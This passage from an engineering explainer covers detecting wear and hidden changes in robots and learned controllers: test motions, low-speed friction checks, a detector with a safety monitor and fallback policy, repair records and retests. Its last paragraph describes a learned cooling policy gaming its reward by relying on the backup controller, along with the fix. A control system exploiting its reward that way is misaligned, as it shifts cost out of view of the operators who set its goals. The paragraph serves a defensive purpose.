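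The program then multiplies the joint's commands by E[G]/E[G²], where G is the uncertain effectiveness. The multiplier is 1.43 if G is known to be 0.7, but 1.32 if G is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, so the correction is more cautious when G is uncertain. Before using the corrected policy for a task, the program calculates a lower bound on its reward, μ − σ·√((1−α)/α), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted reward and α is the accepted risk. For a risk of 10%, the bound is three standard deviations below the mean. If the bound is too low, a fallback policy does the task.

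The team compared the method with seven others, including random testing, all in simulation. The main tests used six standard simulated robots, such as a four-legged "ant" and a running "cheetah". The table gives the percentage of changes each method found.

| Simulated robot | Nguyen and Huynh | Best other method | Random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 55.5 | 32.5 | 8.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 75.0 | 33.5 | 8.5 |
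| Hopper | 98.5 | 98.5 | 88.0 |
| Humanoid | 16.5 | 24.0 | 3.5 |
| Swimmer | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Walker2d | 73.5 | 77.0 | 30.5 |

Most changes to the humanoid therefore went unnoticed even with deliberate tests. In an experiment that limited the number of tests, the method found 20% of changes with two and 48% with four.

The method's advantage was clearest for severe faults. When an actuator kept only 20% of its effectiveness, the method's average reward score was 0.85, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative. In a separate test on a simulated walker and a car, the advantage disappeared when the actuator kept 70% of its effectiveness, because the response was hard to tell from noise. This seriously limits the method's use for detecting wear, since an operator would like to find wear long before a motor has lost 30% of its strength.

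The lower bounds were also not reliable enough for a safety case. In one comparison they failed in 15% of cases, the lowest rate of any method. With fault severities that the calibration had not included, they failed in 27%, even though the program used the fallback 64% of the time. The argument for test motions doesn't depend on these scores, because it follows from the definition of a dormant change. Test motions are a practical way to provide the persistent excitation needed.

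### Measuring wear at constant speed

Engineers can design a test motion in advance for a known kind of wear. The slow, costly wear tests on robot joints measured friction at constant speed, and *Incipient fault diagnosis for robot manipulators based on evolution of friction characteristics* describes a routine check based on the same measurement. The check needs only the motor current and position, which an industrial robot already records.

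The test turns the joint in both directions at 15 constant speeds, ten of them low, and takes less than three minutes. Running each speed both ways removes the effect of weight. If the arm's weight needs 4.9 newton-metres at some angle and friction is 0.3, the motor supplies 5.2 on the way up and 4.6 on the way down. Friction is half the difference, assuming it is equal in both directions. On the robot's base joint, where weight has no effect, the values for the two directions were 15.08 and 14.99 newton-metres.

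Friction is harder to estimate during a robot's normal work because other forces and motions often interfere, as *Machine Learning and System Identification for Estimation in Physical Systems* (2019) explains. It also notes that an industrial robot's own heat often changes its temperature far more than the room does, so testing in an air-conditioned hall is not enough to keep friction steady.

The choice of speeds helps separate the effects of temperature and wear. The team behind the routine check ran a robot for more than 24 hours, then let it cool, measuring friction throughout. At high speeds, most friction comes from the grease and varies strongly with temperature. Temperature matters less at low speeds, where the metal surfaces touch more. In earlier tests, wear appeared first at low speeds, while the effect of temperature obscured it at high speeds.

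Suppose a healthy joint's friction at low speed is 1.0 at any temperature. At high speed, it is 3.0 when the joint is cold and 2.0 when it is warm. Wear adds 0.2 at both speeds, so a warm, worn joint has friction of 1.2 at low speed and 2.2 at high speed. A healthy joint that hasn't fully warmed up could also have friction of 2.2 at high speed, but its friction at low speed would still be 1.0.

Load is harder to separate from wear because it presses the surfaces together, which also raises friction at low speed. The check therefore runs without a load. The team tested a healthy robot 20 times, both cold and warm, to find the normal range of the friction formula's parameters. They defined one region for the parameters that describe surface contact and another for those that describe the grease. A joint needs attention if its contact parameters fall outside their normal region.

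Joints take years to wear, so the team tested the method by putting weights on the robot and treating the extra friction as a stand-in for wear. On the third joint, the contact parameters left the normal region. On the fifth, which carries less of the load, the method detected a 5-kilogram weight but not a 2-kilogram one. The experiment shows that the method can detect a change in surface contact at different temperatures, but a worn joint may not behave exactly like a loaded one.

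A controller that takes wear as an input could use a wear estimate directly. Otherwise, engineers can use the estimate to decide when to retrain the controller or order a new gearbox.

### A detector, several policies and a backup

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier design for live computer systems that combines change detection with a plan for what to do next. The main test used simulated web servers fed with recorded traffic. Some jobs randomly take ten times longer than they should, so the system can send a copy of a late job to another server. Copying too soon overloads the servers, and the best time to wait before copying depends on the traffic. Twice a second, a learned policy chooses one of six waiting times, from 3 to 300 milliseconds, or no copying.

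The design has three main parts:

- A detector classifies the current traffic from the rate at which jobs arrive and how long they take. Each class has its own policy, which explores once, the first time that class appears.
- A safety monitor checks the queues and takes control from the policy when any queue exceeds 50 jobs.
- A default policy then stops all copying until every queue is below 3 jobs, and the learned policy resumes.

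The wide gap between 50 and 3 prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth.

The team's shorter paper, *How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It*, reports that delays during exploration could be ten times as long without the backup. Some runs never learned, and their queues grew past tens of thousands of jobs. Once queues were that long, every job exceeded the longest waiting time, so the system copied every job and made the queues longer still. The learner kept reaching states it had never seen and could not stay in any of them long enough to learn.

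A policy trained in advance on different traffic also did badly. Compared with a policy trained for the traffic it faced, its slowest jobs took 188% longer in one kind of traffic and 38% longer in another. Keeping separate policies prevented the learner from forgetting old conditions, and a detector that was wrong 10% of the time did no harm.

On a recorded day of slowly changing traffic, the full design reduced the delay of the slowest jobs by 22% on average compared with a single learner. A generic detector, which learned to predict the system's next state and declared a change when its predictions failed, did worse than the single learner. With its default settings it created hundreds of models, and after tuning it still couldn't classify traffic that changed smoothly and was noisy throughout. Gradual wear on a noisy machine has the same two features, which is a reason to prefer a measurement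 chosen by someone who knows the machine, such as low-speed friction.

The design only partly applies to wear. The policy cannot change how many people visit a website, so the study has no hidden feedback loop through the traffic. Traffic patterns also return every day, making an old policy useful again, whereas a worn machine returns to an earlier condition only after a repair.

### Records, retests and a backup that still works

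Technicians make many of the changes to a machine, and an operator can detect these without statistics if someone records them. Engineers who read that a chiller's sensor was recalibrated on Tuesday would know why the model's errors jumped and which older data to discard. *Physical AI* recommends storing each robot's hardware version, software and calibration together with its commands, measurements and results. Calibration is specific to each machine, so it can't be copied to another with the same part numbers. Results also need to be kept separate for each configuration, because a fleet's average can improve while the robots with one version of the gripper get worse.

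Records also help the operator choose a remedy. If a camera mount has come loose, the fix is to tighten it and recalibrate. If the policy were retrained to compensate for the loose mount instead, the robot would make errors again once somebody tightened it.

*Physical AI* advises checking the calibration and running a set of physical tests after a repair, before the robot returns to work. Even after twenty successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. Engineers also have to give the cumulative sum a new reference model, or it will flag the repair as a fault.

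A simple backup controller limits the damage from undetected changes, but it can go out of date too. Suppose the backup for the balancing plant is u = −0.10·x, tuned when the machine was new. It stabilizes the plant only while the actuator keeps more than half its effectiveness. At 45% effectiveness, a learned policy with a retrained gain of 0.30 still shrinks deviations by 8.5% per step, so the machine seems healthy. If the safety monitor then switches to the backup, deviations grow by 0.5% per step.

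The monitor's limit can also be out of date. On the balancing machine with limited commands, a monitor that takes over at 12 units from the target leaves a margin when the machine is new, but acts too late once the machine has worn to half effectiveness and can recover from only 10 units. Engineers can catch both problems by regularly letting the backup run the machine for a short time near its operating point, and by recalculating the limit from the latest wear estimate.

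A learner can also come to depend on the backup. For example, a cooling policy might save energy by letting the water warm to its temperature limit, where the backup takes over and cools it again. If the reward counts only the energy used while the policy is in control, training will favour this behaviour. The policy of Hamadanian and colleagues receives a signal that shows when the backup is active, which could make such behaviour easier to learn. Penalising the policy for every takeover, including the energy the backup uses, removes the incentive. Recording the number of takeovers per week also helps, because a rise can mean that the policy has started to rely on the backup or that the machine has worn.
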